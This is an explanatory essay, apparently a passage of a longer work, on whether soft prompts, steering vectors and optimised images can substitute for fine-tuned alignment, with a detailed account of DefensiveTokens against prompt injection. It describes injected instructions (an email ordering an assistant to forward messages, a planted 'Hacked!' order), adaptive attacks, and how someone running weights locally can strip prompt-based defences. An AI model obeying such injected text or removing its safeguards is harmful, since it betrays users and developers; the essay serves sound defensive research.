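# Can soft prompts, steering vectors and optimised images replace fine-tuned alignment when conditions change?

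## The methods compared, and what replacing fine-tuning would require

Alignment is the work of getting a language model to behave as its developers intend, for example by refusing to help with a crime or answering honestly when the user would prefer flattery. Developers usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the behaviour they want. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define it, so the result is called weight-level alignment. Researchers can also change a model's behaviour while keeping its weights frozen. They learn a few vectors and place them in front of the prompt, add a vector to the model's internal computation, or adjust the pixels of an image until a model that accepts images behaves in the chosen way. These methods take little storage and are easy to switch off. Whether they can replace fine-tuned alignment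 depends largely on how they perform when the inputs differ from those in training, a difference known as distribution shift.

### One request, from text to answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email, and the software pastes the email below the instruction. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. In the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's openly released model family, an embedding has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary holds about 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

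The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this passage as a running sum. Each token has one vector, and every layer adds to it twice:

x_mid = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

Attention brings in context. The layer computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and each one before it. It then adds a weighted sum of the values to the current token's vector, giving more weight to values whose keys match the query more closely. The feed-forward step processes each token separately, using two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. After the last layer, another matrix turns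 the final token's activation into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities. The model samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the summary is finished.

A soft prompt changes a model's input at the embedding level. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put a few trainable vectors P before the embedded text X, so that the model processes [P; X] instead of X. Training raises the probability of the desired output, Pr(Y | [P; X]), by backpropagating the error through the frozen model and updating only P. These vectors have the same length as word embeddings but need not match any word. Some stayed close to the words used to initialise them, but Lester and colleagues could not otherwise interpret what the prompts had learned.

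With a soft prompt, only the input embeddings are trained, and the frozen layers compute the keys and values at the prompt's positions. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) instead trains those keys and values directly at every layer. Later tokens attend to them as they would to ordinary context. According to Li and Liang, this is more expressive than learning embeddings alone, which is in turn more expressive than choosing real words. There are still limits to what any prefix can make a frozen model do.

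Like a soft prompt, an image reaches the language model as vectors in its context, but it has to be encoded first. In LLaVA, the vision-language model that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, a separate vision encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, and a learned projection maps those to vectors of the same dimension as word embeddings. The language model processes them as additional context tokens, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains. Someone optimising an image can therefore use gradient descent, passing gradients back through the language model, the projection and the encoder to the pixels. However, they can set only the pixels, and the encoder and projection determine the resulting embeddings.

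Activation steering changes the model's activations during computation and leaves the text and embeddings unchanged, so it is not an input method. The software running the model replaces the activation h at some layer with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. Researchers often compute v from activations on contrasting examples. Applying it requires access to the model's internals on every call. Steering belongs in the comparison because it also leaves the weights unchanged and because images can be made to imitate it. In *VISOR*, Phute and Balakrishnan (2025) optimised an image to induce activations as close as possible to those a steering vector would produce, and *VISOR++* (2025) describes a single image that does this for two different models at once. Because such images are optimised to reproduce a steering vector's effect, evidence about how steering vectors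 perform when conditions change is also relevant to them.

Fine-tuning, finally, acts on the matrices inside the layers. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) make the same three-part division, in which fine-tuning modifies weights, prompting modifies the input and steering modifies activations. Yet they list soft prompts with LoRA as parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which they define as updating a small subset of parameters while keeping most of them frozen. Because labels in this literature are inconsistent, it is safer to classify a method by where it acts and whether the weights change.

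### Kinds of fine-tuning, and the number of values each method trains

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on pairs of prompts and responses, teaching it to predict each next token of the response. Preference training teaches the model which of two responses is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this through a reward model, a second network trained to score responses. Direct preference optimisation learns directly from the comparisons (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). A newer form of reinforcement learning replaces the reward model with a rule-based check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

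In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) argues that learning from human feedback generalises far better across domains than supervised fine-tuning, partly because it works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. A soft prompt that matches a supervised model may therefore still fall short of a preference-trained one. The training objective also does not determine where the trained parameters are located. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same two objectives to train weight updates, LoRA and steering vectors.

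LoRA is a form of weight-level training that trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + γBA, where A and B are thin matrices and γ is a constant. *LoRA* (2021) describes the pretrained weights as frozen. W itself does stay fixed, but the model multiplies by the changed matrix, so LoRA counts as weight-level alignment. It is also a fair substitute for full fine-tuning in most alignment work. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that the two perform equally on small to medium supervised datasets and in reinforcement learning, and that LoRA falls behind once a dataset exceeds its capacity.

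On a model the size of Llama 3 8B, the methods differ in size by a factor of about two million.

| Method | What training adjusts | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | One vector added at one layer | 4,096 |
| Soft prompt, 5 tokens | Input embeddings | 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 |
| Optimised image | Pixels, 336 × 336 in three colours | 338,688 |
| Prefix, 10 tokens | Keys and values in 32 layers | 10 × 32 × 2 × 1,024 = 655,360 |
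| LoRA, rank 1 | Thin matrices beside every weight matrix | about 3 million |
| LoRA, rank 256 | The same, wider | about 700 million |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | about 8 billion |

The 1,024 in the prefix row is the product of eight key/value heads and 128 numbers per head, a configuration listed in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). The image size is the one *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) gives for LLaVA-1.5. That model's language model has seven billion parameters, but its size does not affect the pixel count.

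The number of values is a poor guide to what a method can do. Xu and colleagues write all the layer-level changes in one form. LoRA adds m·BAh to a layer's output, where h is the incoming activation and m the strength, so the change depends on what the model is processing. A steering vector adds m·Δb, which is the same for every token it is applied to. Soft prompts and prefixes are also fixed, but attention weighs them differently for each token, so their effect can vary with the request. The image has about sixteen times as many values as the soft prompt, but each is confined to the range of a pixel and passes through an encoder built for photographs.

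"Steering" can also refer to methods with many more trained parameters than a single vector. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained small functions that compute a different shift for each activation. Their method came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning in average task accuracy while training 0.04% of the parameters. On an eight-billion-parameter model, that share would be about three million values, which is close to the size of a rank-1 LoRA and several hundred times the size of a fixed vector. The result therefore doesn't show that a fixed vector can come this close to fine-tuning.

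### The standard for a substitute

Adila and colleagues treat fine-tuning as the gold standard and ask when steering can reproduce it. The same approach suits alignment, but there is more to reproduce. Given the same training data, the steered frozen model should match the fine-tuned one on the target behaviour and on general ability, and should still match it when faced with reworded prompts, new tasks and adaptive attackers. This standard is relative, so if both methods fail equally often on new tasks, steering is still a substitute for fine-tuning, though perhaps neither is adequate.

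The condition about data matters because a good dataset can make whichever method uses it look better. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five soft tokens using responses written by the undefended model, which does much to preserve the model's usefulness. They used the same kind of responses to train their fine-tuned baselines. Comparisons like this are scarce. Ostermann and colleagues observe that most steering studies compare one steering method with another or with prompting, and they call for tests on held-out domains and under distribution shift.

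General ability has to be on the list because a method can easily change behaviour in ways that damage it. Xu and colleagues separate preference, the model's leaning towards a target concept, from utility, its capacity to produce a coherent and relevant answer. For example, a model pushed too hard towards praise in a restaurant review may produce a string of happy words instead of a review. In their experiments on two models, stronger intervention moved preference further until it levelled off, while utility was highest near zero intervention and declined from there. This held for weight updates, LoRA and vectors. Two methods should therefore be compared at the same strength of behaviour, to see which reduces ability more. Phute and Balakrishnan checked general ability with about 14,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that their steering images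 lowered the score by at most a tenth of a percentage point. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model can keep picking the right option while its longer answers get worse.

Rewording is the mildest shift. The user makes the same request in different words, in a different order or later in a conversation. A behaviour that disappears under these changes was overfitted to the phrasing of the training set.

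With new tasks, the behaviour has to hold in work the model did not see in training, as when a refusal learned in chat has to hold while the model operates a mail program. Early papers reported encouraging results for frozen models. Li and Liang found that prefixes handled unseen topics better than fine-tuning did, and Lester and colleagues reported an advantage for soft prompts under domain shift. But Li and Liang's test of turning data into text kept the same task and changed only the subject matter, to five categories absent from training. It showed that skill at a task carried over to new subjects, but did not test whether restraint would carry over in the same way.

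A defence's results against stock attacks are a poor guide to how it will perform against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to beat it. On the largest benchmark that Chen and colleagues used, hand-written attacks got past their soft tokens 0.24% of the time, averaged over four models. Attacks partly written by an optimisation algorithm succeeded 48.8% of the time, compared with 95.2% when there was no defence. The 0.24% and 48.8% figures come from different test sets, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

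### Keeping the steering in place

Weight-level alignment is present whenever the model runs, but steering is present only if somebody adds it. So besides meeting the experimental conditions, steering must be applied on every call, and the person it constrains must not be able to remove it. Much of the literature counts removability as a merit. Ostermann and colleagues include reversibility among their criteria for a good adaptation method, and Chen and colleagues designed their tokens so that an application developer could leave them out when security mattered less than the quality of answers. Removability is sensible when developers are protecting their own product, but it is a defect when the developer is the one the model should refuse.

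How serious the defect is depends on who runs the model. A company that serves the model from its own machines can prepend a soft prompt or add a steering vector where no customer can reach it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can omit either one. They could also retrain the weights, so fine-tuned alignment is not permanent, but that takes data and computation, which omission does not require. An optimised image is the easiest to remove, because a user can send a different picture or none unless the operator attaches it to every request, including those that contain only text. Phute and Balakrishnan value the method because it works through the ordinary image input and needs no access to the model's internals. LoRA adapters can also be removable. Thinking Machines describe servers that hold many of them in memory beside one unchanged model, and an adapter stored that way can be removed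 until someone merges it into the weights.

### Two kinds of attack

Chen and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections and limit their defence to injections. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get the model to do what it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is benign and the attack is in the data the model is given. For example, an email that the assistant has to summarise might contain a line telling it to forward the user's last ten messages to a stranger.

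Success against jailbreaks is weak evidence of success against prompt injections, and vice versa. A model should refuse a jailbreak, but when it faces an injection it should ignore the planted line and go on to write the summary. The available cues also differ. In the setting of Chen and colleagues, markers separate the user's instruction from the external data, so the model can learn to obey only text in the instruction's position. A harmful request from the user appears in that same position, so training that strengthens obedience to the user's instruction gives no reason to expect refusal and might even make it less likely.

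Soft tokens protect a model only while they remain in its input, which is a safer assumption for prompt injection than for jailbreaking. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the soft tokens' exact values but cannot modify them. This is realistic for someone who sends a malicious email, since the user who receives it has good reason to keep the defence on. But a jailbreaker who runs the model on their own machine wants the defence off, and can remove it by deleting the soft tokens' 20,480 numbers from the input.

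## Checking whether a trained input can produce the behaviour at all

Even if nobody removes a soft prompt, it may be unable to produce the desired behaviour, because the frozen model limits what the prompt's vectors can do. A developer can learn a good deal about this limit before training the prompt by examining a single attention head and what the model's pretraining covered.

### What a prefix does to one attention head

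Each attention layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel with their own queries, keys and values. Take one head and the current token's query q, and write k_j and v_j for the key and value of token j. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the head weights token j by exp(q·k_j), so its output is:

h = Σ exp(q·k_j) v_j / T, where T = Σ exp(q·k_j)

A prefix adds some keys p_i and values u_i. Call their total weight R = Σ exp(q·p_i), and call the weighted average of the prefix values m. The numerator was T·h and is now T·h + R·m, while the denominator is now T + R. Therefore:

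h_new = (1 − λ)h + λm, where λ = R / (R + T)

He, Ma and colleagues derived the formula in this form in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021). λ is the share of attention that this query gives to the prefix. The head scales down the output it would have produced without the prefix and adds a vector that doesn't depend on the keys and values of the user's text.

If the prefix has only one position, m is the same vector every time and only λ varies. A longer prefix offers more directions, since m can be any weighted average of its values. In practice, m seems to change little between inputs once the prefix is trained. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) found in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that attention was divided among the prefix positions in nearly the same way whatever the input. In their version of prefix tuning, the frozen model derives each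 position's key and value from a single trained vector. They suspect that one vector cannot be good at both attracting attention and setting the direction of the change.

The formula also holds for a soft prompt, at every layer. The prompt comes first and tokens attend only to what precedes them, so the keys and values at its positions are the same whatever the user writes. For the same reason, the formula holds for an image placed before the text. It does not hold for soft tokens placed after the text, because the deeper layers compute their keys and values partly from the text. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether such suffixes can do more than prefixes.

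### Long inputs dilute a prefix

Suppose a prefix has 10 tokens and the head gives every prefix and input token equal weight. λ then falls as the input gets longer. With 100 input tokens, it is 10/110, or about 9%. With 10,000, it is 10/10,010, or about 0.1%, and the head's output is almost exactly what it would be without the prefix.

Training can compensate for longer inputs by learning prefix keys that match most queries strongly. To keep a 9% share at 10,000 tokens, each prefix token would need a hundred times the weight of an input token. But on the 100-token input, the same prefix would then take 91% of the attention, leaving little for the user's request. Real heads spread their attention less evenly, often concentrating on a few tokens, and λ can be large for some queries and small for others. A prefix can therefore keep its influence where it matters if the queries there match its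 keys strongly enough.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025, *PrefixMemory-Tuning*) think this trade-off is the main reason prefix tuning does badly on modern models. They compared a 32-token prefix with LoRA on three classification tasks, training on one example per class. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the prefix reached 5.6% accuracy on labelling emotions, against 36.2% for LoRA. It reached 21.3% against 67.4% on questions about dates, and 61.3% against 90.1% on sorting encyclopedia abstracts by topic. The gaps were smaller on Qwen2.5 3B, at about 6 to 9 points.

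Their remedy takes the prefix out of the weighted average. The head's original output stays at full strength, and a trained matrix adds a term computed from the query. This did better than LoRA on all three tasks with both models, which supports their diagnosis somewhat. However, the new matrix is more expressive than a prefix, so the improvement could come from that instead. They varied the length of the prefix but not the length of the input, so they didn't directly measure dilution by long inputs. The repaired method is also no longer an input, because it adds about 17 million trained values to the layers of the 7B model.

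In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove related results for hard prompts, meaning prompts made of real tokens, as answers get longer. If the prompt's length grows more slowly than the answer's, its average effect per token of the answer goes to zero. If the prompt is far longer than the answer, the model tends to give the same answer to any two queries that have the same length and the same last token. Prompts whose length stays proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least on some transformers. These results describe behaviour in the limit, so they can't be used to work out the length at which a particular model runs into either problem. A short refusal is probably easier to produce than a cautious tone sustained through a long report, because the model settles the refusal within a few tokens of the prompt.

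### Whether a prefix can redirect attention

Petrov and colleagues also deduce from the formula that a prefix multiplies a head's attention on every token of the text by the same factor, 1 − λ. If the head gives one word three times the attention of another, it will still do so with any prefix in front. Full fine-tuning can alter that ratio because it can change the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

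They tested this with very small transformers. They trained one, with a single layer and a single attention head, to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a one-token prefix got 0%. The pretrained head attends to the smallest digits first, but descending order requires it to attend to the largest first.

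Prefixes did much better when the model had already learned the skill. Petrov and colleagues trained a four-head model on a mixture of four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. When nothing indicated which task to do, the model did each about a quarter of the time. A one-token prefix made it do the chosen task with 90% to 98% accuracy. In a deeper model trained on the same four tasks, a 12-token prefix reached 93% accuracy on a combination absent from training, sorting up and then adding one. But it reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs (3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1), which requires counting, unlike any of the four training tasks. The number of trained values was not the obstacle, because a rank-1 LoRA with exactly as many as the prefix learned to count with 92% accuracy in a four-layer model, where the prefix got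 0%.

Results from large models complicate this. Wang, Chen and colleagues plotted attention in the final layer of Llama 2 7B Chat, leaving out the prefix positions and rescaling the rest, and found that prefix tuning had substantially changed the pattern among the real tokens. They also compared the internal representations of Qwen2.5 3B before and after training, using a similarity score on which 1 means unchanged. The score was 0.998 for LoRA and 0.824 for a 32-token prefix. The plots are better evidence than the similarity scores, because by the formula above a prefix can shift representations without redirecting any attention. However, the plots cover only two example inputs.

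The two findings are compatible because the restriction applies to one head with given inputs. At the first layer the inputs are the embedded text, and Petrov and colleagues confirmed on a Llama model that a prefix there leaves relative attention unchanged. But the prefix alters that layer's output, which is the next layer's input, so the next layer can attend differently. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. In the second layer, the score between tokens i and j has four parts: a term involving only the prefix, a term that depends on token i, a term that depends on token j, and the original score scaled down. Through the j term, a prefix can raise attention to every token that has a certain feature. Changing how i and j interact, so that a new kind of query attends to a new kind of token, requires changing the matrices. Feed-forward steps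 between the layers make the effects more complicated, and nobody has an equally clean account of a model with dozens of layers.

An earlier abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* called soft prompts and prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning. The April 2024 revision calls them "potentially less expressive", so Petrov and colleagues seem to have become more cautious. For large models, the claim that a prefix cannot change what the network attends to is false as stated. Prefixes are still plausibly much better at selecting existing skills than at creating new ones.

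If a prefix only selects among a model's existing skills, it will not erase useful or harmful ones, whereas fine-tuning sometimes erases useful ones. Petrov and colleagues argue that if a prompt can bring out harmful behaviour in a fine-tuned model, and prompts cannot create new skills, then the alignment training must have masked the behaviour rather than removed it.

### A dataset no soft prompt can fit, and a network any prompt can program

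A stronger impossibility result needs only two training examples. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) take a single transformer layer with fixed weights and construct two inputs, [x1, x0] and [x2, x0], which end in the same token x0 but require different outputs there. Because the query at x0 is the same in both cases, the prompt contributes the same vector m, and only the share λ can differ. To produce the required output for the first example, m must lie in a range of directions set by the target and by what the layer computes without the prompt. The second example requires m to lie in another range. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues choose x1 and x2 so that the two ranges do not overlap, which means that no prompt of any length can produce both outputs.

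They checked this on three such datasets with ten-dimensional tokens. Lengthening the soft prompt reduced the error only up to a point, while training the feed-forward weights brought it almost to zero, as did a rank-2 LoRA. The difficulty arises when the same words have to lead to different results depending on what came before them, in a way the layer does not already support.

They have not extended the construction to several layers, but they do prove a limit for deeper networks. If every layer responds weakly enough to changes in its input, the network never maps two different inputs to exactly the same output, and a soft prompt of limited size cannot fit data that require two inputs to share an output. This does not rule out a uniform refusal, because different output vectors can still give the highest score to the same word.

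In the same paper, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues prove a result that appears to contradict all this. For any desired accuracy, there is a transformer that can approximate any function from input sequences to output sequences when given the right soft prompt, provided the function does not change too abruptly. The proof rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions. Each function gets its own prompt, and the transformer is built to carry out whichever function the prompt identifies. Petrov, Torr and Bibi reach a similar conclusion for prefixes in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024), with a network whose attention pattern never has to change.

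The impossibility result takes a layer as given and shows that there is data it cannot fit, whereas the universality results use a network designed so that prompts can program it. Petrov and colleagues had already constructed a transformer in which one soft vector holds a complete table of answers, though they note that someone who had the complete table would not need a learning algorithm. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are ten billion ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token question. A single soft vector can specify any of them, while a single real token can specify only ten.

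An ordinary language model is somewhere between these extremes. Its training included a lot of text in which earlier instructions determine later text, so prompts can program it to some degree. Neither theorem specifies that degree, but looking at what pretraining covered helps to judge it.

### Prompts as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a pretrained model as a predictor that has to work out which task it is facing. Here a task is a source of sequences, such as a coin with a particular bias, and pretraining draws on many tasks without labelling them. The predictor with the lowest average error is then the Bayesian one:

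P(next token | context) = Σ over tasks of P(next token | context, task) × P(task | context)

The model makes a prediction for each task and weights it by how probable that task is, given the context. A prompt is part of the context, so it acts as evidence about which task applies. The model's parameters determine the possible tasks and their starting probabilities, and a prompt cannot add new tasks.

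Prompting can therefore work almost perfectly when the target is a single task to which pretraining gave some probability, because a long enough prompt of real tokens will make the predictor assign nearly all its probability to that task. It can fail in two cases. The first is when the target is a mixture of tasks, since evidence usually narrows the possibilities to one. The second is when the task is substantially novel, meaning that it needs behaviour unlike that of any pretraining task. A coin whose exact bias never appeared in pretraining would not count as novel if similar coins did appear. Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to say what would count as novel for the largest models, because nobody knows their pretraining tasks explicitly.

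Their experiments use coin flips because the ideal predictions are known exactly. They pretrained small networks on sequences of 100 flips, each from a coin whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then tuned the networks on sequences of 50 flips from a new source, using six-position prefixes or various kinds of weight training, and tested them on sequences of 200 flips.

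Genewein and colleagues found that a soft prompt could make both a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of sequence network, predict optimally for a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. They also tried every possible prefix of six real flips, and none achieved this. The ideal predictor for the pretraining coins shows why. After n flips, k of them heads, it gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). A prefix of one head and five tails yields 2/8, or 0.25, which is close to 0.2, but later flips can still change the estimate substantially. If the next five flips are heads, it rises to 7/13, or 0.54, although the correct prediction for the target coin is still 0.2.

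The other target was a mixture in which half the sequences came from a coin with a 0.2 chance of heads and half from a coin with a 0.8 chance. An ideal predictor starts by giving heads a probability of 0.5 and soon identifies the coin. After five heads in a row, the odds are 0.8⁵ to 0.2⁵, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the 0.8 coin, so it gives heads a probability of 0.799. The unprompted predictor, which allows for any bias, gives (5 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 6/7, or 0.857.

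Prompting a predictor pretrained on all biases with three heads and three tails gives it evidence for a fair coin, even though this prompt seems natural for the mixture because the two coins balance out. After five further heads, the predictor has seen eight heads in eleven flips and gives 9/13, or 0.692. This is too low, and further off than the somewhat too high estimate it gives without the prompt.

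| Heads in a row | Ideal for the two-coin mixture | No prompt | Prompt of 3 heads, 3 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.680 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.857 | 0.692 |
| 20 | 0.800 | 0.955 | 0.857 |

No other sequence of flips would solve the problem, because starting from a uniform range of biases, any evidence gives a distribution with at most one peak, and the target has two. This limit depends on the pretraining as well as the target. If pretraining had used only two coins, with biases of one third and two thirds, an evenly split prompt would leave both possibilities open, and a mixture of the two would be easy to produce.

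In the experiment, soft prompts improved predictions for the mixture but did not reach the optimum, even when extended from 6 to 25 positions. Full weight tuning reached it, and so did LoRA on the transformer. Both also kept performing well far beyond the 50 flips used in tuning.

### What soft prompts add

The Bayesian theory strictly covers only prompts of real tokens. A soft prompt can put the network into internal states that no real token sequence of the same length produces, as it did for the single coin. Petrov and colleagues tried each of Llama 7B's 32,000 real tokens as a prompt and got 24,426 different completions. By varying one soft vector, they got 46,812 without exhausting the possibilities. Steering vectors can also produce activations that match no text prompt.

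Genewein and colleagues also tuned soft prompts on transformers with random weights and no pretraining. The prompts brought predictions fairly close to optimal for the two-coin mixture. They must be exploiting whatever computations the random network happens to perform, since there were no pretraining tasks for them to provide evidence about. But the predictions got worse quickly after the 50 flips used in tuning, so relying on this kind of effect is risky when conditions change. Soft prompts did very little for an untrained LSTM.

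The coin experiments give two reasons to expect more from a soft prompt than from a written one, and one clear case where the soft prompt still fell short of weight tuning. They do not show that weight tuning is always better. Weight tuning also changes the model's behaviour on everything else, and Genewein and colleagues cite work in which models generalised better from information in their context than from information trained into their weights.

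### A check before training

A developer can check whether the model already shows the wanted behaviour under some prompt by trying instructions, role descriptions and worked examples on the frozen model. The results should be measured on inputs that weren't used to write the prompts. If the behaviour is conditional, the test needs inputs that meet the condition and inputs that don't.

Suppose the aim is for an assistant to decline to diagnose illnesses and instead suggest seeing a doctor. Most chat models will do this when asked to, though not every time. A soft prompt can then select a behaviour the model already has, and training the prompt can probably make that behaviour more reliable.

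It is a worse sign if separate prompts produce the two halves of a behaviour but no prompt produces both. Suppose a company wants the model to give its own security staff detailed help with attack code and refuse everyone else. If one prompt makes the model help everyone and another makes it refuse everyone, a compromise between them may make it half-helpful to everyone. In that case, the developer should expect to train weights. Trained inputs can still produce some conditional behaviours. The soft tokens of Chen and colleagues stopped most hand-written prompt injections, perhaps because the models could already tell the user's instruction from external data.

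If no prompt produces the behaviour, the model may lack a skill the behaviour requires. For example, if a model cannot distinguish malicious machine code from harmless code, training a few vectors at the front of its input will not teach it to refuse only the malicious kind.

A failed search for a written prompt is weak evidence, however. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable written prompt of reasonable length exists is NP-complete, even with a single training example, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Soft prompts can also succeed where written ones fail. The next step is to train a soft prompt and a small LoRA on the same examples, as Petrov and colleagues did with the counting task. If LoRA succeeds and a longer soft prompt still fails, the data are adequate and the frozen model is the likely obstacle. The comparison should include inputs as long as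 those the model will process in use, because a prefix that works on 100 tokens may have little effect after 10,000.

The number of examples matters too. Yu and colleagues bound the gap between a hard prompt's performance on the examples and its performance on new inputs from the same source. For a prompt of five tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary, guaranteeing a gap of at most ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 52,000 examples. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer are often enough, but the number required grows in proportion to the prompt's length. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs from a different source.

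## Training a soft prompt for safety and comparing it with fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues compared a soft prompt with LoRA for one safety behaviour, resistance to prompt injection. They trained five DefensiveTokens separately for each of four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, and compared them with three fine-tuned defences. Two of these defences use the same data and loss as the soft tokens, so the main difference is which parameters are trained.

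The fine-tuned defences follow two earlier methods. StruQ puts the user's instruction and the external data in separately marked parts of the input, and uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to answer the instruction whatever the data contain. SecAlign keeps this separation but trains on preferences, so that the model favours an answer to the user's instruction over an answer to the injected one. Chen and colleagues trained StruQ both by updating all the weights and through LoRA, but trained SecAlign only through LoRA. On Llama 3.1 8B, their LoRA adapter has about 27 million values, about 1,300 times as many as the five-token soft prompt.

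### From training data to five vectors

The training data start as 51,000 examples from Cleaned Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The undefended model answers each one, and its answers become the training targets. Half of the examples stay as they are, which trains the tokens to leave ordinary answers unchanged. The other half have an instruction injected into their data, in one of two styles, but keep the same targets. For example, if the task is to summarise an email, the target is still the model's summary of the original email, without the injected instruction. Because the model wrote all the targets, the tokens don't also have to be trained to match another writer's style.

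Training begins with five soft tokens, each a vector of 4,096 random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Gradient descent then adjusts only these vectors, t, to lower the loss −log p(y | [t; x]), where x is the embedded input and y the target answer. One pass over the data took about an hour on four A100 graphics processors. Fine-tuning needs similar computation because both methods send gradients through the same network. Soft tokens therefore save storage but little training time.

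In ordinary prompt tuning, every example shares one task, but here the instruction differs between examples and the same five vectors have to work with all of them. The software also has to distinguish trusted text from untrusted text, so Chen and colleagues put the instruction in each model's system message and the data in the user message.

### Choosing the number, starting values and position of the tokens

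Chen and colleagues tested their design choices on AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 instructions. They measured usefulness by win rate, the share of answers that GPT-4o judged better than GPT-4 Turbo's. To measure security, they took the 208 instructions that come with data and planted an order to print "Hacked!", strengthened in three ways. They report results for the most successful of the three. One success in 208 is 0.48%, so differences of half a percentage point mean very little.

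| Soft tokens | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Falcon3 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.4% | 69.2% | 84.6% | 93.3% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 38.9% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 2.9% |

A single vector stopped nearly all of these attacks on the two Llama models, which supports the idea that these models could already tell an instruction from data. Falcon3 and Qwen2.5 needed five vectors. Using 20 made Falcon3 safer but lowered its win rate to 28.3%, from 29.2% with five and 30.7% with none.

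The other tests used Llama 3.1 alone. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the vectors, greatly affected security but had little effect on usefulness. At 0.01, one token gave no protection, with attacks succeeding 71.6% of the time, and attacks still succeeded 23.6% of the time with five tokens. At 0.1, attack success fell to 0.5% for both lengths. At 1, it rose again to 11.1% for one token and 3.4% for five. But with 20 tokens, attacks succeeded less often at 1 (0%) than at 0.1 (7.7%), so comparing prompts of different lengths requires tuning the learning rate for each.

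Random starting values worked better than values taken from text. When Chen and colleagues started a single token from the embedding of a space, attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time, against 0.5% from a random start. With 20 tokens, they also tried starting from a sentence telling the model to obey the system part and ignore instructions in the user part. That stopped every attack but lowered the win rate to 25.7%, from 29.0% with a random start. But Lester and colleagues had found that starting from text worked best for ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues suspect that word embeddings are too small to start from, because the optimiser has to enlarge them before it can reach a good solution.

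Usefulness depended most on where the tokens were placed. Tokens at the end of the input stopped every attack, but the win rate fell to 10.7% with one token, 5.1% with five and 14.6% with 20. Tokens at the start may do better because they affect how the model processes the data, whereas the model reaches tokens at the end only after it has processed an injection in the usual way. Those tokens can then only change the answer, and forcing it away from the injection may spoil it. This explanation is likelier than Chen and colleagues' suggestion that tokens at the start can attend to everything after them, because in these models the later text attends to the soft tokens instead.

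The outcome depends little on the random start. In five training runs on Llama 3.1, attack success on SEP, a benchmark of about 9,100 injections, ranged from 1.5% to 4.2%, and the win rate stayed between 53.1% and 54.4%.

### Why the preference objective is harder for soft tokens

StruQ's loss only raises the probability of the right answer. SecAlign's also uses a wrong answer, the one the model would give to the injected instruction. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, give the objective, which is direct preference optimisation. Write y⁺ for the answer to the user, y⁻ for the answer to the attacker, p for the model in training and p₀ for the undefended one. The loss is then:

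−log σ(β [log p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x)])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant. For a soft prompt, p(y|x) becomes p(y|[t; x]).

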